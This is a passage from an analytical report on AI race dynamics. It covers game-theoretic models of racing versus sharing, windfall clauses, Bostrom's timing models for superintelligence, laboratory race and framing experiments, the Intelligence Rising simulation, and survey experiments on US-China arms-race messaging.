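That result depends on the formula levelling off. If the side instead values an amount x at its square root, half the prize is always worth about 71% as much as the whole. The side would then do better to race than share if it had a 75% chance of winning everything, but not if it had a 60% chance, whether the prize is 10 or 10 million. The next table shows how likely a side must be to win for racing to be the better choice.

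| How the side values the prize | Prize of 10 | Prize of 100 | Prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − exp(−x/20) | 56% | 92% | almost 100% |
| Logarithm of total wealth, starting from 20 | 55% | 70% | 83% |
| Square root of x | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Rank alone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Drexler's essay uses a logarithm to represent the value of wealth, so every doubling counts equally. In a footnote he admits that this is unrealistic, because most people would care much more about going from $100,000 to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million. If he is right, the value people place on extra wealth falls faster than the logarithm implies, which helps his argument.

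The last row is the most damaging to it. Someone who cares only about rank might value first place at 1, a tie at 0.5 and second place at 0. A 60% chance of first place is then better than a tie, however large the prize is. If racing adds a chance d of a disaster that is as bad as coming second, racing is worth 0.6 × (1 − d), which exceeds 0.5 as long as d is below one sixth. A worse disaster lowers this limit. If the disaster is valued at −1, d must be below one sixteenth.

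Economists use the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on rank. Drexler thinks great wealth would soften the competition for them, because everyone could live well even if some people remained far richer than others. He is less confident about power over other people, which he calls "problematic". His hopes also depend on defence becoming strong enough that one country's resources need not threaten another, a claim he says needs more investigation.

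Bostrom and colleagues' intuition about power may be right for most people, but those who run governments or AI companies have often spent decades competing for power. Even a leader with modest ambitions might refuse to share if she feared that the rival would use its half to dominate her country. Describing AI as a source of abundance wouldn't remove that fear.

Companies may also ignore the size of the prize because they weigh risk against the percentage increase in their profits. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology. Stopping is permanent, but a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. A disaster would end both firms' profits. If the rival's technology stays where it is, a firm gains by continuing as long as the percentage increase in its profits exceeds the added risk of disaster.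 For example, if another month of development would raise profits by 3%, the firm should continue if the added risk is 1% and stop if it is 5%. Multiplying all profits by 1,000 would leave both percentages unchanged, so greater wealth alone wouldn't make these firms more cautious.

### Making a promise to share believable

A side that gives up its chance of winning everything needs some assurance that it will actually get a share. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies make a binding promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits, and that they make it before any of them is close to earning such sums. The longer report by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), also called *The Windfall Clause*, includes a sample schedule based on a company's annual profits as a share of world output:

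| Slice of profits, as a share of world output | Portion donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company whose profits equaled 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of them. Apple would have owed nothing in 2018, when its profits were about 0.06% of world output.

Signing early would be cheap because few companies will ever owe much. In the report's example, a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 would owe $488 billion annually if it did. Discounted for the low odds and the delay, the promise costs about $650 million today, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

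O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to help people who lose their jobs, limit inequality, prevent unrest and strengthen the norm of developing AI for everyone's benefit. They mention racing only briefly, suggesting in the 2019 paper that distributing the money internationally "could diminish adversarial international competition for the benefits of AI".

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, worked out the effect on racing by adding the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The donations give losers something from the winner's success, so coming second is less bad. In effect, the clause multiplies enmity by

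(1 − τ) / (1 − τ × w)

where τ is the share of the prize that the winner donates. The other term, w, is 0 if a firm values the donated money as highly as its own profits and 1 if it considers the donation as bad as a disaster.

A leader that is 0.3 ahead of its rival at full enmity chooses a safety level of 0.3. If w is 0.2 and the winner must donate half the prize, the leader's safety level rises to 0.54. Under the sample schedule, it would rise only to 0.33 if the winner's profits were 2% of world output, and only to 0.49 if they were half of world output. If w is 1, the clause has no effect, so the choice of causes that receive the money matters for safety as well as fairness.

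Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain by joining a windfall clause, a promise to share the winnings, especially when the race is dangerous. Firms rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. The analysis assumes that the winner can divide the prize, which is possible with money but not with rank. In their version, the promise takes effect only if every competitor signs. They acknowledge that a company with transformative AI might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects that the clause would mainly benefit the firms' managers, which would concentrate wealth and power in their hands and could make the race worse.

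Sharing the lead raises the same problem of trust as sharing the profits. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who said "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a pause. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. If trust is middling, they may either do the same or stop at once. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

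Better monitoring doesn't always help. When trust is moderate, a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to go first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. To help, a promise of abundance would therefore have to make each firm trust the other more, which a vivid account of future riches might not do.

### The cost of delay

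About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence might save most of them, and compares building it to a risky operation on a patient with a fatal disease. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let medicine keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building it immediately therefore increases life expectancy if

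(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is based on average life expectancy, and people may reasonably care about more than that. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

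His next model includes that option. People keep dying at the ordinary rate during the wait, but the risk from AI falls as research advances. The table shows a simple calculation that uses his figures of 40 and 1,400 years, a starting risk of 50%, and research that cuts the remaining risk by a fixed percentage each year.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
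| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay is short if research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough. In Bostrom's results, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the starting risk is very high and research is slow.

In his more detailed models, people should wait longer if they value each additional year of life less than the last, and should wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. Giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor also shortens the wait, since they have less to lose and may not survive a long delay.

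Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People who oppose every delay therefore can't easily cite the paper for support. But a government that believed a rival was close behind might find a pause at that point especially hard to accept.

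He also warns that a pause could backfire by moving development to less careful countries, or by causing a recession that makes people see the world as a fight over limited resources. Advances in ordinary medicine, by contrast, could make waiting less harmful. If people were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years without AGI, a 50-year delay would harm them less than a ten-year delay does at present death rates. Cures from less powerful AI could therefore weaken the case for hurrying to superintelligence.

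In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter predicted that people would quote it as vague support for acceleration and ignore the many moral and practical problems it assumes away. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't claim the paper's moral standpoint was correct and that he was examining one part of a complicated question.

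### Whose lives count and what waiting achieves

This standpoint counts only people who are already alive. In 2003 Bostrom showed that, if future generations count too, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A ten-year delay would lose one part in 100 million of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than that.

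Delay is still risky on this view, because a war or an engineered plague could destroy civilisation in the meantime, and existing AI systems may be dangerous too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes the danger of advancing AI from the danger that continues during a pause. An extra month of delay is worthwhile if what researchers learn in that time reduces later danger by more than the waiting adds.

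Suppose civilisation faces a 0.1% chance of destruction each year until a successful superintelligence removes the danger. As before, the risk of launching starts at 50%, and research cuts it by 10% a year. Someone who cares about the very long future should wait about 38 years, until the launch risk is just under 1%. Counting only existing lives gave a wait of 9.4 years and a launch risk of 19%. If the yearly chance of destruction is 1% instead, the wait for someone who cares about the very long future falls to about 17 years.

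The speed of safety research can widen this disagreement. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year and the background danger is 0.1%, someone who counts only existing lives should launch at once, while someone who counts the long future should wait about 170 years. If research achieved nothing, neither would gain by waiting. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how fast the risk would fall, and the rate may depend on when the pause comes. Someone who thinks researchers need advanced systems to study will expect little from an early pause, while someone who thinks governments mainly need time to write rules may expect more.

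Some people who take the long view would not wait until the danger has almost disappeared. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that selfish people who want to survive should accept larger risks.

The kind of abundance matters as well. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a planner who weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. How much risk the planner accepts depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. On a measure of this, the square-root formula scores 0.5 and the logarithm scores 1. Above 1, the planner accepts very little risk, however fast AI would make the economy grow. At 1 or below, the planner accepts much more, and more still if growth would be faster.

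The diminishing returns that make racing look foolish can also weaken the case for hurrying towards cheap goods. But Bostrom cites a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones in which the acceptable risk rises greatly if AI also reduces death rates. A speech that promises cures therefore gives its audience a better reason for haste than one that promises only higher incomes.

Wealth could also make people more careful. Jones and others have argued that as societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less and extra years of life matter more, so spending more on safety makes sense. In a 2020 paper that Bostrom also summarises, Leopold Aschenbrenner used this reasoning to defend faster growth. He argued that a society might be safest if it passed quickly through the period when it could build doomsday technologies but wasn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disasters.

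These calculations about existing lives assume that the benefits reach everyone. If only one person in ten received the treatments Bostrom imagines, average life expectancy would still rise to 176 years, and launching immediately would still improve the average at any risk below 77%. But nine people in ten would bear the risk and gain nothing. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would die with everyone else if it went wrong. They argue that fairness entitles her to part of the benefits if it goes well. Doubts about sharing also weaken the argument against racing, because a side that expects its rival to keep everything would not expect a half share if the rival won.

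## Laboratory games and strategy exercises

Models of AI races assume that competitors work out what is best for them and then do it. Researchers test this assumption in laboratory games by paying people according to their choices. They can also change a word in the instructions while keeping the payments the same, which is the cleanest available test of whether the word affects what people choose.

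### A technology race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Each participant played a company in a "technological race" against another participant, and the winner would achieve "technological supremacy". The instructions didn't mention AI. Han also led the earlier work that simulated safe and unsafe developers competing in pairs.

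In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice.

- A Safe move took a company one step forward, and an Unsafe move took it 1.5 steps.
- Two Safe players earned 1 token each for the round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody knew when the race would end.
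- The player who had gone furthest won 100 tokens, worth £2. Players who tied got 50 each.
- A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who tied faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

The prize was so much larger than the earnings from each round that the incentives are easy to work out. The table shows average earnings in tokens for a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

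| How the players behave | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 each | 27 each | 7 each |
| One is Unsafe once, the other always Safe | 109 for the Unsafe player | 103 for the Unsafe player | 99 for the Unsafe player |

At the two higher risk levels, a pair does far better if both players always choose Safe than if both always choose Unsafe. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a Safe rival breaks the tie and wins the whole prize at a small risk, so each player is tempted to be slightly less careful than the other.

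Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Han's earlier model gave some reason to expect this, since its threshold for safe behaviour to prevail was 78%. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves.

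Neither hypothesis held. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and people who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose it. One possible reason is that a small advantage over a rival who chose Safe paid almost as much at 90% as at 60%.

After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. In a simple comparison, this rate is significantly higher than in the other groups. However, the researchers ran the three groups one after another between June 2024 and July 2025, and the participants differed. South Africans made up 69% of the group with a maximum risk of 10%, but 23% of the group with a maximum risk of 60%. The difference is not statistically significant in analyses that adjust for nationality, other characteristics and the influence of paired players on each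 other.

### Rivals and race position

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had. In one of their simpler analyses, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4. People who started with an Unsafe move also tended to make more of them later.

Because the researchers chose these analyses after the preregistered ones had failed, the results are better treated as hypotheses for another experiment. The results also depend on the statistical method. Some pairs may have contained two people who liked to play Unsafe, which would make each appear to respond to the other. In an analysis that gives each pair its own baseline, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplies the odds that the player chooses Unsafe next by only about 1.3 when the player's own last move was Safe. This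 result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker still. In the most detailed analysis, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The effects of position and habit are hard to separate in this game because a player can get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than the rival.

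To interpret the results, the researchers modelled a population with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. If players reliably imitate whoever earns the most, the model predicts that most will always play Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10%. At 60%, copiers who start Unsafe do best, and at 90%, copiers who start Safe do best. The model matched the participants most closely when earnings had very little influence on whom its players imitated. Real players evidently behaved much more randomly than the rational competitors in most models of AI races.

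If players do respond mainly to each other, a report that a rival is cutting corners might affect a company's behaviour more than a warning about danger would. But participants in this experiment watched their rival make each move, whereas people who hear a speech about a rival may not believe it.

The experiment also can't show the effect of describing development as a race, because every participant read the same wording about a race. It examines how people behave in a race, but can't show how much Unsafe play the competition caused, since every participant developed the technology against a rival.

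### Changing only the name of the game

Other researchers have changed a game's name while keeping its incentives the same. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had pairs of players play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds, telling some that it was the Wall Street Game and others that it was the Community Game. They ran one experiment with American college students and another with Israeli pilots and their instructors.

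The name had a large effect on cooperation, both in the first round and overall. People who predicted how the players would behave expected a much smaller effect. They relied on the players' reputations, which did not distinguish those who cooperated from those who defected.

*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) puts the difference at 34.6 percentage points in a seven-round game with 48 players. It lists ten other experiments with names or labels, including four more that compare a community name with a financial one and give a figure. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) compared a Community Game with a Stock Market Game, and *Playing a different game* (Columbus, Münich and Gerpott) used "community" and "stock exchange". Brandts and Schwieren (2009) used similar names, and De Haan and Van Veldhuizen (2015) compared a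 community name with a banker's game.

| Experiment | Game | Players | Extra cooperation under the community name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma, seven rounds | 48 | 34.6 points |
| Ellingsen and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 448 | 18.5 points |
| Columbus and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 204 | 10.7 points |
| Brandts and Schwieren | Public goods game, one round | 93 | −0.5 points |
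| De Haan and Van Veldhuizen | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 52 | −8.9 points |

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among the group. The figure for this game is the difference in the share of their money that players contributed.

The two largest studies found more cooperation under the community name, but the increase was much smaller than the 35 points in the 2004 result. The effect is probably real in some settings, but the 2004 figure is a poor estimate of its usual size. Four other studies on the list compared a label with no label, and none found a statistically significant difference.

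### How a name changes behaviour

A game's name could make people want to cooperate, or it could change what they expect the other player to do. Ellingsen and colleagues tested these explanations with variations of their game. In one, only one of the two players chose her own move. If the word "community" made people kinder, it should still have made her more cooperative, but the effect of the name vanished. It also vanished when the players moved one after the other, so that the second knew what the first had done. The researchers concluded that the names worked by changing expectations.

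Experiments with the dictator game, in which one person (the dictator) divides money and the other has no say, support this. *Do People Care about Social Context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2011) tested labels in this game and, according to the 2023 list, showed that superficial labels leave people's preferences unchanged. *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* (Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz) varied whether the instructions referred to giving or taking. The wording changed behaviour and beliefs in the prisoner's dilemma but had no effect on dictators.

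Players' expectations of each other matter in a prisoner's dilemma, even though defecting earns more money whatever the other player does, because many people are happy to cooperate as long as others do too. For them, a prisoner's dilemma in money is a trust dilemma, so the game's name can change their choice, as the formal models suggest race talk could.

In a related explanation, Columbus and colleagues propose that a game's name affects how much players think their interests conflict. Someone who hears "stock exchange" may assume that one player's gain is the other's loss, even if the payments reward cooperation. Describing AI development as a race could encourage the same assumption.

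The researchers who compiled the 2023 list also ran an experiment with 188 people in Zurich. They called a public goods game the Community Game, the Wall Street Game, the Environment Game or simply a game. Each player in a group of four received 20 points and could contribute any number of them. The experimenter multiplied the total by 1.6 and shared it equally, so each point contributed returned only 0.4 points to the contributor but 1.6 to the group.

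In a single round, players contributed about 11 points whichever name they saw, and the name did not affect how much they expected others to contribute. Players also stated how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. In each version, between 60% and 77% of players were conditional cooperators, who would give more if others did.

The participants then played ten rounds, each with a new group. Contributions started at similar levels but diverged. Across the ten rounds, players gave an average of 11.2 points in the Community Game, 8.3 in the unnamed version and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game. Most of the benefit of the community name came from people who had already shown, in a separate task, that they cared about others' earnings. In the last round, these people still gave 67% of their points in the Community Game but only 29% in the Wall Street Game.

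This result suggests that a name might matter more as people interact repeatedly. But the researchers ran only two sessions for each name, and players in the same session reacted to one another, so a few generous people in one session could have raised the average. The friendly name encouraged cooperation, but contributions in the Wall Street Game were not significantly lower than in the version without a name, so there is little sign that the competitive name discouraged it. Describing AI development as a race might therefore reduce cooperation less than describing it as a shared project increases it.

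*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports a reversal of the usual result, with higher contributions under the Wall Street name in a repeated game where some players moved first and others followed. Once the researchers accounted for what players expected of each other, the name no longer made a difference. Expectations again seem to explain the effect, but here the same two names shifted them in the opposite direction, so an audience's response can't be reliably predicted from the wording alone.

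### Whether calling a game a race would matter

None of the eleven label experiments on the 2023 list used the word "race", and Fernández Domingos and Han's review of earlier work mentions no study that varied this word in a game about AI. Researchers could easily test its effect by reusing the Safe and Unsafe game and telling half the pairs that they were in a race for supremacy and the rest that they were two companies developing a technology. If the payments, risks and number of steps were the same, any difference in Unsafe play would come from the description.

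Existing experiments give conflicting evidence about how calling the game a "race" would affect play. If a game's name works by helping players guess what a stranger will do, the word "race" should matter most in the first round and less as players see each other's moves. In Zurich, however, the name had no effect at first and a growing effect later. The prize for finishing first might also make the game feel like a race even if the instructions don't call it one.

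Even a neutral description might not remove the race framing. Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game*, found that players given a neutral description may supply their own interpretation, with effects about as large as a label's. People who have heard for years that the United States and China are racing might think of a race as soon as a game mentioned AI.

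Such a result would be harder to apply to governments. Two players in a laboratory usually know nothing about each other except that both have read the same instructions, so a label helps each guess what the other will do. American and Chinese officials have intelligence reports, past dealings and domestic politics to go on, so they may learn little from a phrase in a speech. They may also hear different phrases, or interpret the same one differently.

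On the other hand, officials hear race language far more often than an experimental subject hears the name of a game, and they have to guess about secret projects. A laboratory experiment could show whether the word "race" can change behaviour when the incentives are the same, but not how much it changes a government's decisions. Like the formal models, it would show even less about voters, who aren't choosing a move against a rival.

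### Acting out an AI race

*Intelligence Rising*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), describes a role-playing game that researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State developed to help decision-makers test their assumptions about AI. Players usually form four teams, typically representing the United States, China, an American technology company such as Microsoft or Alphabet, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu.

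Each turn represents about two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to fund, and it can keep either decision secret. Teams can sign treaties, recruit researchers, steal each other's work or start a war. A facilitator decides the outcomes, sometimes by rolling dice. If a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, another roll determines whether it is safe, and the odds are better if the players have invested in safety research.

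*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players. The groups included AI companies, think tanks, insurers, students and people at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. More than half the players already worked in AI development or governance in at least ten games, and more than half were training to do so in at least 15 others.

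The facilitators gave rough descriptions of how often teams raced or cooperated:

| What the teams did | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when all research was public | Almost always |
| Governments raced by backing companies | In most games |
| Governments competed directly to develop AI | In a large minority |
| The side that was behind attacked the leader | In quite a few games |
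| Teams agreed to slow down or develop the most advanced AI together | In a few games, usually with at least one side cheating |
| A team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern | Never |

The last result occurred even though the facilitator explicitly offered the team a chance to delay in almost every game. Some teams had paused development earlier, which often led to a better outcome, and almost every game had at least one team that championed safety. But company teams that had spent much of the game telling others how important safety was often cut corners at the end.

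If real companies behaved the same way, persuading their leaders that AI is dangerous would not be enough to make them wait, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

These observations deserve less weight than a controlled trial because the facilitators had no comparison group. They didn't brief some players about a race and others about a shared project, or remove the rewards for winning from half of the games. Nobody can tell from the 43 games how much of the racing came from the players' beliefs and how much from the rules.

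The rules pushed players towards a race. The designers deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and set up the game so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early. A session also ends after a few hours, so a team on its last turn has no later rounds in which to benefit from restraint. The result has no consequences outside the game, so a player may deploy a dangerous system just to see what happens.

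The facilitators also influenced the outcomes they later described. All three had helped create the game, and they judged the results of the players' actions, compared notes and wrote the paper. They filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory and some client reports for the rest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these sources of bias but give no counts for most of the behaviour in the table, so another researcher couldn't check whether "most games" meant 25 or 40.

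The players were mostly young, educated and well-off people from Europe and North America, and many had an interest in AI risk. Their backgrounds are especially relevant to one of the more surprising observations, that teams playing China took safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States. This shows how the players imagined the Chinese government, which may act differently.

An exercise like this can still suggest possibilities that a two-choice experiment leaves out, such as cheating on a treaty or attacking the leader. To learn whether race talk makes those choices more likely, facilitators could randomly assign each group one of two briefings and keep the rules the same. Observers who didn't know which briefing a group had received would also need to record each delay, agreement and betrayal. With one result per group, even 43 games would give only about 21 results per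 briefing, enough to detect a large effect but not a modest one.

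## Experiments with messages about an AI race

Message experiments are better evidence than laboratory games of how talk of an AI race affects voters. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the answers that is too large to be luck must come from the texts.

### Arms-race arguments in 2018

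An early experiment of this kind comes from Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on American attitudes to the technology. The polling firm YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults for them in June 2018. Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. The 510 people in the control group read nothing more. The others also read one of three texts:

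- The *nationalist text* (505 people) argued that the government should invest much more in AI, and work with American technology companies, to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a national security official, who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The *war-risk text* (493 people) warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control, and that accidents could escalate into cyber or nuclear war. It ended with Elon Musk's remark that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
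- The *common-humanity text* (492 people) gave the same warning but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He said that AI might be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but that with proper management researchers could "create AI for the good of the world".

All participants then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some US advantages. The second statement is more closely related to AI safety because its examples of cooperation included common safety standards.

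| Text | Agree with more military AI | Disagree | Agree with cooperation | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War-risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common-humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the war-risk text had a clear effect. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter of the Center for the Governance of AI's report that covers the experiment, reports that this text lowered agreement with more military spending by 27%. This can't mean 27 percentage points, because the share of people who agreed was only three points lower than in the control group. The larger changes were that fewer people agreed strongly (18%, compared with 23% in the control group) and more disagreed. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average answer was about 0.62 in the control group and 0.43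 among those who read the war-risk text, or 31% lower. The 27% is probably a similar comparison of averages.

A rough calculation from the published answers suggests that a gap this large would appear about 2% of the time if the text had no effect. But the experiment tested three texts on two statements, which gave six chances to find such a gap, and the probability of finding at least one by luck is around 10%. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, which makes the result more credible, but it is still a single modest effect.

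Another odd result is that the common-humanity text had no effect on support for military spending, even though it contained the same warning about accidents and war. If that warning had been what persuaded people, both texts should have changed that support. Perhaps the quotations made the difference, because Musk blamed the competition itself, whereas Hawking blamed badly managed AI and ended on a hopeful note. A reader could agree with Hawking and still want the American military to have more AI. The gap between the two groups may also be partly due to chance.

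Readers of the war-risk text agreed significantly more with cooperation than with military spending, while the other groups rated the two about equally. The gap arose mainly because the war-risk readers were less supportive of military spending. Their support for cooperation was hardly any higher than the control group's.

The nationalist text didn't increase support for military spending. This may be because the spending statement already included the text's main argument, that the United States must not fall behind China. The experiment could also have missed a small effect. With about 500 people in each group, it could reliably detect a change of about nine percentage points in the share who agreed, but would usually miss a change of three or four points.

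People's answers to the two statements were almost unrelated. The correlation was −0.05, where −1 would mean that everyone who favoured one policy opposed the other. Even among readers of the war-risk text, it was only −0.12, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. Unlike many politicians, the public evidently did not treat keeping up with China and cooperating with it as opposites. The Center's researchers concluded that anyone who wants to warn people about an arms race has to explain the trade-off, and suggested testing opinion articles or videos that argue military investment makes cooperation less likely.

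The low correlation may exaggerate how compatible respondents found the two policies. Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, and their answers would hide part of a real conflict between the two views.

### A control group that had heard about the race

The experiment is seriously flawed as a test of race framing because everyone, including the control group, first read that an arms race was beginning. It therefore compares reading about a race with an added argument to reading about a race without one. If the opening sentence made people more hostile to China or more worried about AI, it did so in all four groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal that effect.

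The two statements repeated the idea of a race. One mentioned falling behind China and the other mentioned the dangers of an AI arms race, so even a group that had not read the opening sentence would have encountered the idea in the questions.

Earlier in the questionnaire, each person had rated five of 13 problems that AI might cause. For 766 of the 2,000 people, one of the five was the danger of an arms race between the United States and China. Its description included the sentence about the arms race and almost the same warning as the war-risk text. More than a third of the control group had therefore probably already seen most of the war-risk argument, which would make the text look less effective than it was.

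Of those 766 people, 56% said it was very important for governments and companies to manage the danger of an arms race carefully. Between 53% and 64% said the same of the other 12 problems, which ranged from biased hiring software to cyber attacks. In this survey at least, describing AI as an arms race didn't make careful management seem more important than describing its other dangers did.

Many respondents may have believed the US and China were in a close contest before they read any message. In a separate part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe had roughly half of the sample rate American AI research and the rest rate China's. About 46% rated American research above average or the best in the world, and 53% rated Chinese research that highly. Respondents who already thought China was ahead would have learned little from a message about a race.

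A cleaner experiment would give one group a text about AI that mentions no rival and another group the same facts with the race added, then ask both about a safety measure without mentioning China. Detecting a five-point difference in support with reasonable confidence would take roughly 1,600 people in each group, about three times as many as in the 2018 study.

### Imagining a crisis with China

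A researcher working on ways to prevent conflict over AI tried a more vivid message on 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk. About half of them first imagined being president of the United States. In the scenario, China's most advanced AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, and China was about to give it control of its systems, including its armed forces. The president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate military strike, and 38% of these participants authorised it.

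Both groups then estimated the chance that the United States and China would take each of four cooperative steps in the next 100 years.

| Step | Without the scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
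| Moving most AI research into a jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher after the scenario, and a simple test that combined them gave a p-value of 0.040, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. This fits the idea that a frightening account of a race could encourage cooperation. However, the participants were estimating whether cooperation would happen, so their answers don't show whether they wanted it. For example, someone could expect a near-disaster to scare both governments into signing a treaty without having an opinion on whether the treaty would be a good idea.

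Two later studies, with 39 and 40 participants in the United States, measured attitudes instead. In the first, participants answered a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligence, and by the end most had concluded that nobody should have it. The second used a crisis scenario like the one above. Neither produced a significant change in support for international cooperation.

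That support was already high. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement in both studies was above 6 for the statement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI, and between 5.6 and 6.1 for the statement that a joint international project would be better than a competitive race. The first statement is easy to agree with, since most people would probably object to one country having sole control of almost anything.

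These samples are far too small to support firm conclusions. With about 21 people in each group of the first pilot, one unusually optimistic person can noticeably raise the group's average. If individual estimates typically varied by 25 percentage points around the average, the nine-point increase for the weapons agreement would be consistent with a true effect anywhere from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about 25. Detecting a true increase of six points, which is typical of the table, would take around 270 people in each group. The four answers are also likely to be related, because a person who is hopeful about inspections is likely to be hopeful about a pause too. A combined test that treated them as independent would overstate the strength of the result.

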